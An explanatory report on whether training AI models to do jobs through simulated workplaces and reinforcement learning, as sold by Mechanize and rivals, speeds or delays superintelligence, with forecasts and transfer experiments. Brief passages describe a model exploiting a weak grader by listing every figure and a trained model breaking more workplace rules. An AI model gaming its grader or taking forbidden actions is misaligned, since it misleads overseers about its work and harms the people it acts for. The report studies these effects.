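# Does automating particular jobs with AI hasten or delay superintelligence?

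## What is the question, and how do AI systems learn job tasks?

AI companies now train their models to do particular jobs, such as fixing software bugs or answering customer complaints. Some of the training material is recordings of people at work. The rest comes from simulated workplaces, where a model practises a task and a program marks the result. Several of the companies that buy this material also hope to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. People who study the risks of AI disagree about whether teaching models to do jobs would bring superintelligence closer, delay it by absorbing effort that would otherwise go towards it, or make little difference.

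### Mechanize and the dual-use question

The dispute became concrete in April 2025, when three former researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that measures progress in AI, founded the company Mechanize. *Announcing Mechanize Inc* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) gave its aim as "the full automation of the economy". The founders proposed to build simulated work environments, tests and training data covering everything people do at their jobs, including long projects with no clear criterion of success and work that depends on colleagues. They expected most of AI's value to come from ordinary labour rather than from "geniuses in a data center", an allusion to a phrase of Dario Amodei, the head of the AI laboratory Anthropic. As a measure of the potential market, they cited total wages of about $18 trillion a year in the United States and about $60 trillion worldwide. AI suppliers would presumably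 earn much less than that, because they would be competing with one another.

On its website, Mechanize describes itself as a software company that builds reinforcement learning (RL) environments and sells them to the leading AI laboratories. An RL environment is a simulated workplace in which a model attempts tasks, a program grades the attempts, and RL trains the model on the grades. Mechanize does not train models and plans no consumer product. It began with software engineering because a program can grade code, according to *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (Dina, 2026). So although its pitch was about ordinary labour, the company started with an occupation that AI laboratories themselves depend on. Because it sells to those laboratories, what a model learns in its environments goes into some of the most general AI systems in existence, rather than into a separate accounting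 or coding package.

In August 2026 Business Insider reported that Google was negotiating to license Mechanize's technology and hire some of its roughly 35 staff, who would evaluate and develop Google's own models. The price under discussion was more than $1.5 billion. Mechanize would survive as a company and keep its technology under the terms being negotiated at the time, according to the Chinese outlet 智东西's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026). By 12 September Google had completed the deal, and Besiroglu had been at its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, since August, according to a report relayed in IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026).

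Mechanize has many competitors. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Deeptune, which simulates the daily work of accountants and customer support staff, had raised $43 million. Stanciuc (2026) reported in October that Plato, which has a very similar product, had raised $16 million from investors including Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI. Sales seem to be growing very fast, though the best figure comes from one unnamed person. The Information reported that annualised revenue at Fleet, another seller of RL environments, rose from $1 million to more than $60 million within about a year.

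The launch of Mechanize upset many people who worry about superintelligence. Zvi Mowshowitz published a long response in his newsletter, *You Better Mechanize*, in which he argued that data that teaches AI systems to do jobs is "dual use", an arms control term for technology that serves both a benign and a dangerous purpose. For example, a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. The benign use of job data is what Mowshowitz calls mundane utility, the everyday practical benefit people get from AI, such as work done faster or more cheaply. The dangerous use is progress towards superintelligence. This report takes up the question he then asked, "Which use dominates?"

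Mowshowitz has no objection to mundane utility; he wants more of it. His worry concerns general capability, which is skill that shows up across many unrelated tasks, including tasks that a model's training never covered. He thinks job data at the very least complements a model's raw reasoning ability, in that a model able to use office software and follow a plan for days gets more out of whatever intelligence it has. Plausibly the data is also "extra fuel" for that intelligence, since more varied training material could make a model smarter across the board. (Others replied that Mechanize was a welcome turn towards specialised AI, and critics doubted that anything so broad counts as specialised.)

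Mowshowitz thinks the answer depends on how near superintelligence is. If it is decades away, as the founders of Mechanize expect, then automating jobs mainly brings everyday practical benefits, and accelerating it could make sense. If it is close, the same work leaves less time to prepare, and would be worthwhile only if the tasks to automate were chosen very carefully. This framing is reasonable, but it omits how much the work speeds up superintelligence. Even if superintelligence is close, training AI in a given batch of simulated offices might bring it forward by a day or by a year, and we should view the company that built them quite differently in each case. Estimating the size of the effect requires some knowledge of what the training does to a model.

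### How a model learns a job

In pre-training, the first stage of building a language model, a developer feeds the model a huge amount of text, and the model repeatedly predicts the next token, a word or fragment of a word. After each prediction, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct token more probable. This gives the model wide knowledge and considerable reasoning ability, but much less skill at carrying a job through, because people seldom write down every step they take at a computer. *How to fully automate software engineering* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) compares this shortage to training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, on only the text that existed in 1980, and says that no amount of computing power would have made up for the missing data.

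Everything after pre-training is called post-training. It usually starts with imitation. People do the job, someone records each action, and the model learns to predict the next action just as it earlier learned to predict the next word. Scale AI's *Off-the-Shelf Frontier Data*, a catalogue for AI developers, offers recordings of professionals working step by step in ordinary office applications. Imitation quickly gets a model to a passable standard, but recordings of competent work contain few examples of recovering from mistakes, so a model that departs from the recorded steps has little to copy.

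In reinforcement learning, a model learns from a score instead of an example. The training environment needs tools that the model can operate, a starting state, and a grader that inspects the outcome. According to The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*, the tools in Mechanize's simulated offices include an email inbox, the messaging program Slack, a code editor and a browser. Besiroglu compared building one of these environments to making "a very boring video game".

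Here is an invented but typical task. A supplier has emailed an invoice for $1,840, but the purchase order in the accounting system is for 20 chairs at $82 each, or $1,640. The model's only instruction is "Deal with this invoice." A good clerk would put the payment on hold and write to the supplier about the extra $200. The grader therefore checks that the invoice is on hold, that no money has left the account, and that the supplier has received a message containing the figure 200. An attempt scores 1 if it meets all three conditions and 0 otherwise.

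The training software now runs the model on this task eight times from the same starting state. The attempts differ because a model picks each token partly at random. Suppose they turn out like this:

| Attempts | What the model did | Score | Score minus group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Opened the purchase order, held the invoice, wrote to the supplier about the $200 | 1 | +0.625 |
| 2 | Paid the invoice without opening the purchase order | 0 | −0.375 |
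| 2 | Held the invoice but never gave the supplier a figure | 0 | −0.375 |
| 1 | Ran out of time while searching the inbox | 0 | −0.375 |

The average score is 3/8, or 0.375. Each attempt's advantage is its score minus that average. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the three successful attempts more probable and those in the five failures less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Group relative policy optimisation, a widely used method that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek introduced in 2024, also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Here that is about 0.48, so the advantages become +1.29 for the successes and −0.77 for the failures. The software then repeats the procedure on thousands of other tasks.

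The algorithm does not identify which step made an attempt succeed, so it strengthens the whole sequence, including any unnecessary steps. The useful step (opening the purchase order before acting) stands out only over many tasks, because it keeps appearing in attempts that score well.

If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the scores. Reinforcement learning therefore can't work until the model succeeds occasionally, which is why Erdil and colleagues want data from human professionals first. The model also learns nothing from the scores if all eight attempts succeed, so sellers of environments have to keep finding harder tasks. Scale AI advertises tasks on which the best current models still fail.

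The grader is the other weak point. If it only searches the message for "200", an email listing every number on both documents will pass, and training will strengthen that habit along with the good ones. Software engineering work is relatively easy to grade because an automatic test can check whether a program runs. Erdil and colleagues point out that it is far harder to grade whether code will be easy to maintain, or whether an agent has understood a customer who doesn't quite know what they want. In May 2025, they also criticized existing environments as crude, with few tools and little opportunity to work with other people.

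This training adjusts the model's weights rather than writing a rule about invoices into it. Some of the change will concern trivia, such as where this accounting program keeps its purchase orders. Some may amount to a habit that is useful in nearly any office, such as checking a claim against the record before acting on it. How much of the learning transfers to other work is an empirical question, and much of the disagreement about Mechanize depends on the answer. Erdil and colleagues conceded that reinforcement learning at the time tended to produce models that did well on the trained tasks and poorly elsewhere. They blamed the data, and expected richer and more varied environments to produce more general skill at acting independently. On their theory, better job training should also improve performance on other work.

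### How researchers measure the result

Researchers measure what a model can do with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed method of scoring. Mechanize also makes benchmarks. Its GBA Eval gives a coding agent 24 hours to write an emulator of the Game Boy Advance, a handheld games console, from scratch, according to 智东西. The same simulated office can serve as a training environment or a benchmark, depending on whether developers use the grades to update the model's weights. If they do, a high score on those tasks may show only that the model has practised them.

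Researchers usually report a pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed, which is 37.5% in the invoice example. With only eight attempts, the standard error is about 17 percentage points, so a rise from three successes to four would be almost no evidence that the model had improved. Some researchers instead count a task as solved if any one of several attempts succeeds. A model with a true pass rate of 37.5% would solve the invoice task at least once in eight independent attempts about 98% of the time. Training that makes a model reliable at something it could already do occasionally will therefore raise the pass rate greatly but barely change the second measure.

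A held-out task is one that researchers keep out of the training data, but it may still closely resemble that data. Researchers might test a model trained on invoices with an invoice from another supplier, a payroll problem in the same accounting program, or a faulty piece of software. Success on the new invoice shows that the model has not simply memorised the old ones. Only improvement on work as remote as the faulty software is strong evidence of general capability. A report that a model "generalises to held-out tasks" can refer to any of these three kinds of task.

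Because retraining a whole model is expensive, many experiments train a small adapter instead, most often by a method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. LoRA keeps the model's original weights fixed and trains a much smaller set of additional numbers. For example, a single grid of weights might measure 4,096 by 4,096, which is about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA adds to it the product of two narrow grids, one 4,096 by 16 and the other 16 by 4,096, which together hold about 131,000 trainable numbers, or 0.8% as many as the original. A company can keep one adapter for invoices and another for payroll, and remove either without altering the underlying model. A laboratory that trains its main model on simulated offices changes the model's own weights, so whatever the model learns there, useful or not, can affect everything it does afterwards. Experiments with adapters may therefore understate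 how much job training changes a model's behavior outside the job.

### Five routes

Job automation could hasten superintelligence through transfer, which is improvement on kinds of task that were absent from the training data. It could also do so through research feedback, if the automated jobs include the programming and experimentation that produce better AI, and through funding, since revenue from automation can pay for larger models. Mowshowitz says the funding effect no longer worries him. Automation could delay superintelligence through diversion, because chips, staff and money that go into automation products are not available for more general AI. Public response could also delay it, since people who lose their jobs to AI, or expect to, may press governments to slow its development.

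## What would count as advancing or delaying superintelligence?

All five routes affect one date, the arrival of superintelligence. Arguments about job automation usually also involve a second date, when AI becomes able to do the job. Someone who says that Mechanize hastens superintelligence probably means that its work moves the arrival of superintelligence to an earlier date. Someone who defends the company may mean only that its work brings useful automation forward by more than it brings superintelligence forward, and both claims can be true.

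Both claims appear in the replies to the launch that Mowshowitz collected. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who campaigns for limits on AI, wrote that automating most labour would "contribute directly to intelligence runaway and disaster", which is a claim about when superintelligence arrives. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, welcomed the company because he wanted specialised AI to advance relative to general superintelligence. This is a claim about order and doesn't contradict Aguirre's.

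### Differential technological development

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that some developers would probably evade bans on commercially valuable technologies, because the world has many independent powers and limited surveillance. He thought people could still influence how fast technologies develop, and perhaps in what order. He therefore proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. Under this approach, for example, governments would promote vaccines and antiviral drugs and delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

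Two people can agree that a project hastens superintelligence and still disagree about whether that is bad. Bostrom thought that getting superintelligence early would help with other dangers, such as self-replicating nanotechnology, and that people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence itself at some point anyway. Mowshowitz thinks an earlier arrival makes a good outcome less likely.

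In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) turned the idea into a principle for governments and funders. They name three kinds of technology worth advancing early: defences, safety technologies and low-risk substitutes. Their main example is low-emission energy, which displaces fossil fuels. They add that the principle is useful only where someone can foresee a technology's effects and change its timing, which they think is sometimes possible.

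An AI that processes invoices is neither a defence against superintelligence nor a safety technology. It could be a substitute if businesses that might have paid for superintelligence were satisfied with it instead. But Mechanize's customers build general models, so its product looks more like a component of those models than a substitute for superintelligence. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, thought such a component would make racing for more raw intelligence more valuable. That weakens the case for calling the company's work differential development, even if the work is very useful.

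### Lead time

Lead time is the number of years between the automation of a task and the arrival of superintelligence. A project can lengthen the lead time even while hastening superintelligence, if it brings the task's automation forward by more than it brings superintelligence forward. Suppose that without a certain project, AI would take over an office task at the start of 2029 and superintelligence would arrive at the start of 2032, a lead time of three years. With the project, AI would take over the task at the start of 2028 and superintelligence would arrive at the start of October 2031, a lead time of 3.75 years.

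*["Slower tech development" can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now](S12)* 

separates these two effects, which it calls ordering and distance from now, and adds a third, how gradually a technology develops. A project could leave the arrival date alone and still make the final approach more abrupt, which that essay treats as a separate reason for wanting slower development.

Whether a longer lead time makes up for an earlier arrival depends on who is using the time. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that speeding up technology is like slowing down everything that doesn't speed up with it. They compare a tenfold acceleration to living through a century of ordinary progress while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Some institutions have fixed delays. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting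 on the Pfizer COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because it must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

A legislature gains little from automated invoicing, so in the example it loses three months. A team of safety researchers might gain. Counting from the start of December 2026, the team has 25 months before AI takes over the task and 36 months after if the project doesn't go ahead. With the project, it has 13 months before and 45 after. If automating the task makes the team *s* times as productive, the team does the equivalent of 25 + 36*s* months of unassisted work without the project and 13 + 45*s* with it. The second total is larger only if *s* is more than 4/3, so automating this one task would have to make the team over a third more productive. Automated programming might do that, but automated invoicing almost certainly wouldn't.

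### Adding up the five routes

Let *S* be the number of months by which a project brings superintelligence forward, with a negative number meaning a delay. Then:

$$S = (1 - r)(T + R + F + D + P)$$

Here *r* is replaceability, the share of the project's effect that others would have produced anyway. The other letters stand for the five routes, with invented values in this table:

| Term | What it counts | Months |
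|---|---|---|
| *T*, transfer | Time saved because job training improves the model at other work | +3 |
| *R*, research feedback | Time saved because AI does some of the research that produces better AI | +4 |
| *F*, funding | Time saved because revenue from automation pays for larger models | +2 |
| *D*, diversion | Time lost because chips, staff and money go into automation products | −2 |
| *P*, public response | Time lost because voters or governments slow AI down | −1 |

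The sum is six months. If replaceability is 0.5, the project brings superintelligence forward by three months, as in the earlier example. Adding the effects is only an approximation because the routes interact. For instance, extra money buys more progress once AI can do some of the research. The signs could also be different. *P* would be positive if people liked automation so much that they resisted limits on AI.

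How much a company advances superintelligence depends partly on how soon someone else would have done the same work. *Differential technological development*, an introduction to Bostrom's idea, raises the worry that steering technology is futile because someone will eventually develop whatever is feasible, but that may take a long time. If a rival would have built the same simulated offices four months later, the first company probably advanced superintelligence by no more than about four months, but it could matter a great deal if the rival would have taken five years.

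Aguirre complained that Mechanize was "just another entrant in the race to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly everything people can). This partly counts in the company's favour, because each entrant in a crowded race is more replaceable and so has less effect. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, pointed to an opposite effect. Good benchmarks focus laboratories' attention, so a company that makes them might cause others to do work they would otherwise have neglected. In that case *r* could be negative, and the company's total effect would exceed that of its own products.

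The value of *r* also depends on whether we are asking about one company or the whole industry. If Mechanize had never existed, Deeptune, Fleet and Plato would presumably have supplied much of what the laboratories wanted. But if nobody had built training data for jobs, no one else would have been there to supply it, and *r* would be close to zero. So one can consistently believe that job automation brings superintelligence much closer and that founding one more company makes little difference.

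### Does it matter how far away superintelligence is?

The arithmetic seems to support Mowshowitz's claim that job automation does more harm if superintelligence is near. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive at the start of 2032, 61 months remain from the start of December 2026, and a project that brings it forward by three months removes about 5% of that time. If it would otherwise arrive at the start of 2045, 217 months remain, and the same project removes about 1.4%.

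The later date comes from the founders of Mechanize. In April 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, an investor in the company, asked them when AI could replace a remote worker. Erdil said around 2045, for "literally everything" that people can do remotely. Besiroglu said to take off "five years or by 20%", which gives about 2040. Erdil's forecast had been considerably longer in *AI Timelines*, a debate from his time at Epoch, where his median was 40 years until AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs. Neither founder seems to have published a new date since the podcast.

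These are not strictly forecasts of superintelligence, which Besiroglu does not consider a useful concept. Mowshowitz thinks superintelligence would probably follow soon after an AI that could do all remote work. Besiroglu said he would change his mind if, for example, an AI could finish an arbitrary new computer game released too recently for its training data to include a guide, or if OpenAI's annual revenue reached around $500 billion. He already thought $100 billion fairly likely.

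The calculation above assumes that the project has the same effect whether superintelligence is near or far. There is little reason to expect that. Here are three invented possibilities, with the share of the remaining time in brackets:

| How the project works | Shift if superintelligence would arrive in 2032 | Shift if it would arrive in 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Saves a fixed number of months | 3 months (4.9%) | 3 months (1.4%) |
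| Cuts the remaining time by a fixed percentage | 3 months (4.9%) | 10.7 months (4.9%) |
| Supplies an ability that AI lacks | 1 month (1.6%) | 12 months (5.5%) |

Mowshowitz's conditional claim holds in the first row. In the second, the share of preparation time lost is the same however far away superintelligence is. In the third, the project does more damage when superintelligence is far away.

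The third row follows from one reading of the founders' argument. Besiroglu told Patel that AI had gained a major new ability about once every three years, or once for every thousandfold increase in computing power. The economy could perhaps afford three or four more tenfold increases before data centres and power supplies took a sizeable share of world output. He thought AI might still lack abilities such as staying coherent over very long tasks, acting independently, and handling images and other media as well as a person does. Mechanize was founded largely to teach AI those abilities.

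If superintelligence is decades away because computing power is scarce, simulated offices can't bring it much closer, and the founders have good reason to be relaxed. If the shortage is of training data, successfully training AI to do jobs might bring superintelligence years closer. The founders cite computing power when they explain why AI will take so long, and data when they explain why the world needs their company. Both shortages could be real, but the more the missing data matters, the less reassuring the 2045 date is.

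At the other extreme, a project may start too late to matter. Building environments, selling them and training a model on them takes months, so a company that starts in December 2026 can do little to change the date of a superintelligence that would arrive in mid-2027.

Mowshowitz's argument is stronger when applied to the benefits. Suppose a project automates a task in 2031 instead of 2035. If superintelligence arrives in 2045, people get four extra years of the automated service. If it arrives in 2032, they get only about one, because superintelligence could have done the task from then on. A near date therefore limits the benefits of automating jobs, even when we can infer little from it about how much the work shortens the time left to prepare.

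### When do forecasters expect superintelligence?

The forecasts of 2026 differ partly because they concern different milestones. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses several. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an Automated Coder as AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for that milestone was mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. Top-Expert-Dominating AI, a higher milestone but still below superintelligence, is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

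In August the AI Futures Project explained a simple way to estimate the first of these dates. Kokotajlo guessed that AI was making coding at the leading companies twice as fast, that a twentyfold speed-up would correspond to an Automated Coder, and that the speed-up minus one was doubling every five months. That quantity has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the milestone falls in spring 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the group derived from surveys of Anthropic's employees, it falls in late 2027. The estimate is therefore sensitive to the doubling time, which rests largely on programmers' impressions of their own speed.

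In the autumn, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In response, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of reaching it in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people are overreacting.

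Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, put the chance of superintelligence arriving within a year at about one in three, according to HeadTopics' *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」 OpenAI財団理事が開発の一時停止を提言* (2026). By superintelligence he meant AI far beyond human ability and powerful enough to overthrow a government.

Forecasts on the website Metaculus are later, although they concern something less demanding than superintelligence. Its question about the "first general AI system" requires a machine to pass several tests, including some that involve robotics and a two-hour conversation in which judges try to identify it as a machine. The median answer was mid-2030 in February 2025, as MacAskill and Moorhouse noted, and October 2032 by July 2026. By contrast, FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) found that all the individual forecasters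 it followed who revised a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam thinks the short forecasts rely too heavily on well-defined tasks that a program can grade. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google, where AI completed much shorter pieces of real work than the forecasts implied. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completed 80% of the time also grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. The objection is serious because real research is messy. But Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic, the company METR studied, so his findings and METR's may both be accurate.

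None of these dates can serve as the date "without the project" in the lead-time example, because they are forecasts for a world in which laboratories keep buying job training data, and so already include whatever effect that has. The AI Futures Project's forecasts also assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no delay from government intervention. Its model assumes that training data improves in step with algorithms. Lifland suspects that modelling data separately would make his forecast a little later, at least where AI-generated data is a poor substitute for real data.

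Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's superintelligence laboratory, gives data of this kind a much larger role. According to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he said in November that superintelligence was very close and that AI no longer needed more raw intelligence to outperform people in every field. He said it mainly lacked technical setup, context and know-how specific to each field. If he is right, companies like Mechanize are selling much of what AI still lacks, and their effect on when superintelligence arrives depends on whether a model has to learn that know-how one job at a time.

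## Does training on one kind of job make a model better at others?

Experiments from 2026 suggest that training a model on one kind of job can make it better at others. In four studies, researchers trained an existing model on a collection of tasks and tested it on benchmarks from other sources, where its scores usually improved. In the most striking case, training on office work made a model better at software engineering.

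All four studies come from Surge AI, which sells training data and RL environments to AI developers. The company profits if customers believe that its data improves models generally, and nobody outside it seems to have repeated any of the experiments. But its papers give a lot of detail, including some failures, so readers can judge how much they establish.

### From office work to software

*Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta et al., August 2026) describes training an openly available model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, on 363 office tasks. The tasks involved documents, spreadsheets, calendars, web research and file management, often several at once, and none involved software engineering. The paper's example of this sort of work is reviewing a company's software subscriptions and recommending which contracts to renew, renegotiate or cancel. The model would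 have to find the contracts, collect usage figures from each product's dashboard, convert the prices to a common basis, and notice if a rarely used tool supports something important. A successful attempt at a training task typically took 30 to 40 rounds of tool use.

Qwen seldom completed these tasks before training, so Surge first had it imitate a stronger model, Kimi K2.6. Kimi attempted the 363 tasks, and Qwen learned to reproduce 3,000 of Kimi's best attempts. Surge then applied reinforcement learning to the same tasks, with eight attempts at each, and rewarded each attempt for the share of the grader's criteria it met. In both stages, Surge trained a LoRA adapter.

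Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, put the same trained model through more tests. These are the combined results, with one attempt per task:

| Benchmark | Type of work | Before (%) | After (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out office tasks | The same as in training | 10.0 | 27.5 | +17.5 |
| Toolathlon | Long tasks across many applications | 22.2 | 31.8 | +9.6 |
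| SWE-Bench Pro | Resolving issues in real codebases | 20.5 | 26.3 | +5.8 |
| τ²-Bench | Customer service conversations | 54.8 | 60.1 | +5.3 |
| BFCL-V4 | Calling software functions correctly | 55.7 | 59.2 | +3.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Difficult command-line tasks | 44.9 | 47.7 | +2.8 |

Some of these changes rest on very few tasks. Successes on the held-out office tasks rose from 4 to 11 out of 40, and the 2.8-point change on Terminal-Bench 2 amounts to two or three of its 89 tasks.

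The SWE-Bench Pro result is more reliable. The trained model solved about 42 more of the 731 tasks than the original. Neither paper gives a confidence interval, but Ritchie and colleagues report that the trained model solved 77 tasks that the original failed. A net gain of 42 means it must also have failed about 35 that the original solved. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance far less than once in a thousand times, so this trained model was very probably better at software engineering. Surge did only one training run, so it is unknown whether a second would produce a similar improvement.

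It is less clear that the office work was responsible. Qwen may have copied a stronger model's general working habits from the 3,000 attempts, and those habits could help with software even if the office tasks taught it nothing else. Surge did not test the imitation stage separately from the reinforcement learning. The training also overlapped with programming. Mehta and colleagues list 27 categories of training task, and one is work in a terminal, the text interface through which coding agents usually read files and run programs.

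Surge's reward was partly for effort, according to the same paper. An attempt that met fewer than half the criteria could still receive up to 0.40, with 0.05 for each of the first six tool calls, 0.05 for ending normally and 0.05 for using more than three different tools. An attempt that met one criterion in ten but received all of these rewards would therefore score 0.40 instead of 0.10. Some of the gain may come from the model giving up less often. An earlier round of tests fits this explanation, since the score on Toolathlon's office tasks rose from zero to 16.5%, and a model that scores zero may be failing to produce anything worth grading. Surge did not run a version without the reward for effort.

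Ritchie and colleagues also didn't compare office data with software data. They say their experiment can't rule out that a laboratory that wanted a model that was better at programming would have gained far more from 363 software tasks. If so, office data brings superintelligence closer only to the extent that laboratories add it to software data. A laboratory that replaced software data with office data might even slow its own progress.

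When Surge continued the reinforcement learning for a second and third pass over the same tasks, performance stopped improving and then fell. Mehta and colleagues think a greater variety of tasks would be more useful than more repetition. That would help companies that sell tasks, and it also means that any general benefit from job data probably depends on a continuing supply of new data.

### What carried over

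Ritchie and colleagues explain the result with what they call "goal-directed execution", the ability to stay on track during a long piece of work. They describe a model's work as a loop in which it chooses an immediate goal, acts, updates its picture of the situation, and checks whether it has reached the goal. Large goals break into smaller ones, each with its own loop. The researchers reconstructed one successful attempt at an office task and counted 53 loops, nested up to ten levels deep.

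They divide this ability into four parts, and found examples of each in both office work and software:

- **Goal formation** is choosing the right next step. One task asked how often clicks on a homepage led to store views. The original model divided clicks by store views, got rates above 100%, remarked that this was strange and carried on. The trained model divided store views by clicks.
- **State construction** is collecting the relevant information and keeping hold of it. In a market research task, the original model found formulas where it expected numbers and discarded those entries. The trained model reopened the workbook and read the calculated values.
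- **Goal stability** is remembering the main requirements while fixing a smaller problem. The original model correctly ruled a first-year statistics course out of a second-year timetable. It then added the course back while repairing an overloaded semester, and claimed that every course met the rule.
- **Verification** is checking the thing that matters. In a software task, the original model confirmed that its new functions existed, but didn't check whether other parts of the program still called the old ones. The trained model searched for those calls and updated them.

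Measurements across all 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks show the same pattern. The trained model ran a formal software test in 73.3% of its attempts, up from 37.5% for the original model, and it started testing earlier. It asked to read files about as often, but only 14.3% of what it read repeated something from earlier in the same attempt, down from 22.5%. Its changes added an average of 112 lines of code, down from 416.

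The increase in testing seems to me the most persuasive of these figures, because the office tasks included no software engineering and testing was not part of the reward. If the model had learned a general habit of checking its work, we would expect it to test more. But here too, the habit could have come from Kimi K2.6's attempts.

The four-part explanation is more speculative. The researchers developed it while reading tasks that the trained model had newly solved, using Claude Opus 4.8, another AI model, to trace where each failed attempt went wrong. Examples chosen this way will nearly always show the trained model behaving better. The 35 or so software tasks that it newly failed might show it forgetting requirements or skipping checks, but the paper does not analyse them. The researchers also did not vary the training tasks to see which features strengthen which part of the ability.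 They present the causal explanation as a hypothesis and acknowledge that greater persistence or better instruction-following could account for part of the gain.

### How far the gains reach

Surge had already found some transfer from training on a single simulated company. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, trained an open model called GLM 4.6 on 1,000 customer support tasks at Corecraft, a fictional online retailer of computer parts. Corecraft has more than 2,500 linked records of customers, orders, products and policies, and 23 tools for working with them. The model attempted each task 16 times, and another AI model marked the attempts against criteria that human experts had written. On 150 tasks kept out of training, the share in which GLM 4.6 met every criterion rose from 25.37% to 36.76%.

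The trained model also improved on three outside benchmarks. On the part of BFCL that tests making several function calls at once, its score rose from 91.0% to 95.5%. On the retail section of τ²-Bench it rose from 68.7% to 76.1%, though that section is also customer service, so it tests much the same job as the training did. Toolathlon is a better test of whether the gains carry over to other jobs, because it includes work such as managing computer clusters and marking coursework. The model's average score there over three runs rose from 18.8% to 25.6%. After training, all three scores were between 25.0% and 26.9%, so a single lucky run is unlikely to explain the gain.

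In the cleanest comparison, *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (November 2026), Mehta and Chen trained five separate adapters for the same NVIDIA model, each on one kind of task: software engineering, following complicated instructions, using tools in a simulated company, reading charts, or answering questions about PDF documents. The training had no imitation stage, so the adapters did not learn by copying a stronger model's examples. On the twelve main benchmarks, each adapter improved the model's performance in its own field by 4.5 to 13.8 percentage points.

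Mehta and Chen then tried the document adapter on AutomationBench, a set of 600 tasks from departments such as sales, finance and human resources. This adapter's training had covered only reading PDFs, with tools for turning pages, zooming, searching and running Python code, whereas the AutomationBench tasks use email, online spreadsheets and other business software. Its pass rate still rose from 13.5% to 21.5%, a gain of 8.0 points (95% confidence interval 5.2 to 11.0). The tool-use adapter, trained on work much more like AutomationBench, gained 12.7 points, from 14.8% to 27.5%. The starting scores differ partly because Surge trained the two adapters on slightly different versions of the model, so the gains are only roughly comparable. Even so, training on PDFs seems to have produced more than half the gain that training on similar tasks did.

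One finance task shows how this could happen. The task was to enter invoices in a tracking spreadsheet in US dollars "at the most recent rates available". The original model failed to find the spreadsheet, used exchange rates from memory, and put the wrong amounts in a new file. The document adapter kept looking and found the spreadsheet, which listed exchange rates by date. Its training had rewarded answers that contained the exact values in a document, so a habit of looking things up would have earned more reward than guessing.

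The model also broke more rules with the document adapter. The share of AutomationBench tasks in which it violated at least one rule rose from 34.7% to 40.0%, whereas with the tool-use adapter the share fell from 37.3% to 32.5%. The difference probably comes from the rewards. In the tool-use training, an attempt that changed something it should have left alone scored zero or less. The document training involved answering questions, so the model could not damage customer records or send emails by mistake. It became better at completing tasks but not at avoiding forbidden actions. If this pattern is common, training on one job could make a model more capable in other jobs without teaching it the restraint they require.

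This was the only time Mehta and Chen tested an adapter outside its own field. Each of the five adapters could have been tested in four other fields, so this result covers one of 20 possible combinations. We therefore don't know whether training on reading documents would improve programming, or whether training on programming would improve anything outside software.

Even within a field, some of the gains disappeared when the test changed:

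| Adapter | Test | Change (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | −0.5 | −2.7 to 1.8 |
| Software | Terminal-Bench 2.1, in the Terminus 2 harness | +1.6 | −2.2 to 5.4 |
| Charts | Chartography, without tools | +0.2 | −2.6 to 2.8 |
| Charts | ChartQAPro, without tools | +0.1 | −0.7 to 0.9 |
| Charts | OCR-Reasoning, without tools | −0.3 | −1.7 to 1.1 |

The adapter gained 11.2 points on Chartography when it could use a Python program and a cropping tool, but essentially nothing without them. The training seems to have taught the model to measure charts with code, while hardly improving its ability to read them without tools.

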